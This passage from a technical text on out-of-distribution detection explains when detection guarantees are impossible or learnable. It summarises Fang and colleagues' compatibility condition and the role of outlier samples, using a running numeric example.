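Fang and colleagues prove that this makes a guarantee impossible when any combination of distributions is allowed. A guarantee can also be impossible when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the classifier has limited flexibility, as a neural network of fixed size does, it may be unable to separate the ID inputs from OOD inputs that lie in the gaps between them.

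When ID and OOD data do not overlap, a guarantee exists if the number of possible inputs is finite and the classifier can represent practically any division of them. For example, an algorithm could accept only the inputs it saw in training. With enough data, these would include nearly every ID input that is likely to occur. This is useless for images, because there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the algorithm would reject almost every new ID photograph.

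The more useful way to get a guarantee is to restrict which OOD inputs can occur. Fang and colleagues show that if only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each ID distribution, one classifier must do nearly as well as possible against all the permitted OOD distributions at once. In the example, the condition fails if both situations are permitted. It holds if OOD inputs can lie only above 2, because accepting inputs from 0 to 1 is then always best.

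Methods without outliers depend on some such restriction, even if it is unstated. For example, a density estimate can detect OOD inputs only if they fall where ID inputs are rare, and a classifier's features can detect them only if they lack what those features respond to.

Outliers can supply the missing information instead, but only if they come from the right region of the input space. In the example, a sample of the OOD inputs that the model will meet in use would show which situation applies, and detection would become an ordinary classification problem with one extra class. Outliers between 5 and 6 would not help tell the two situations apart.
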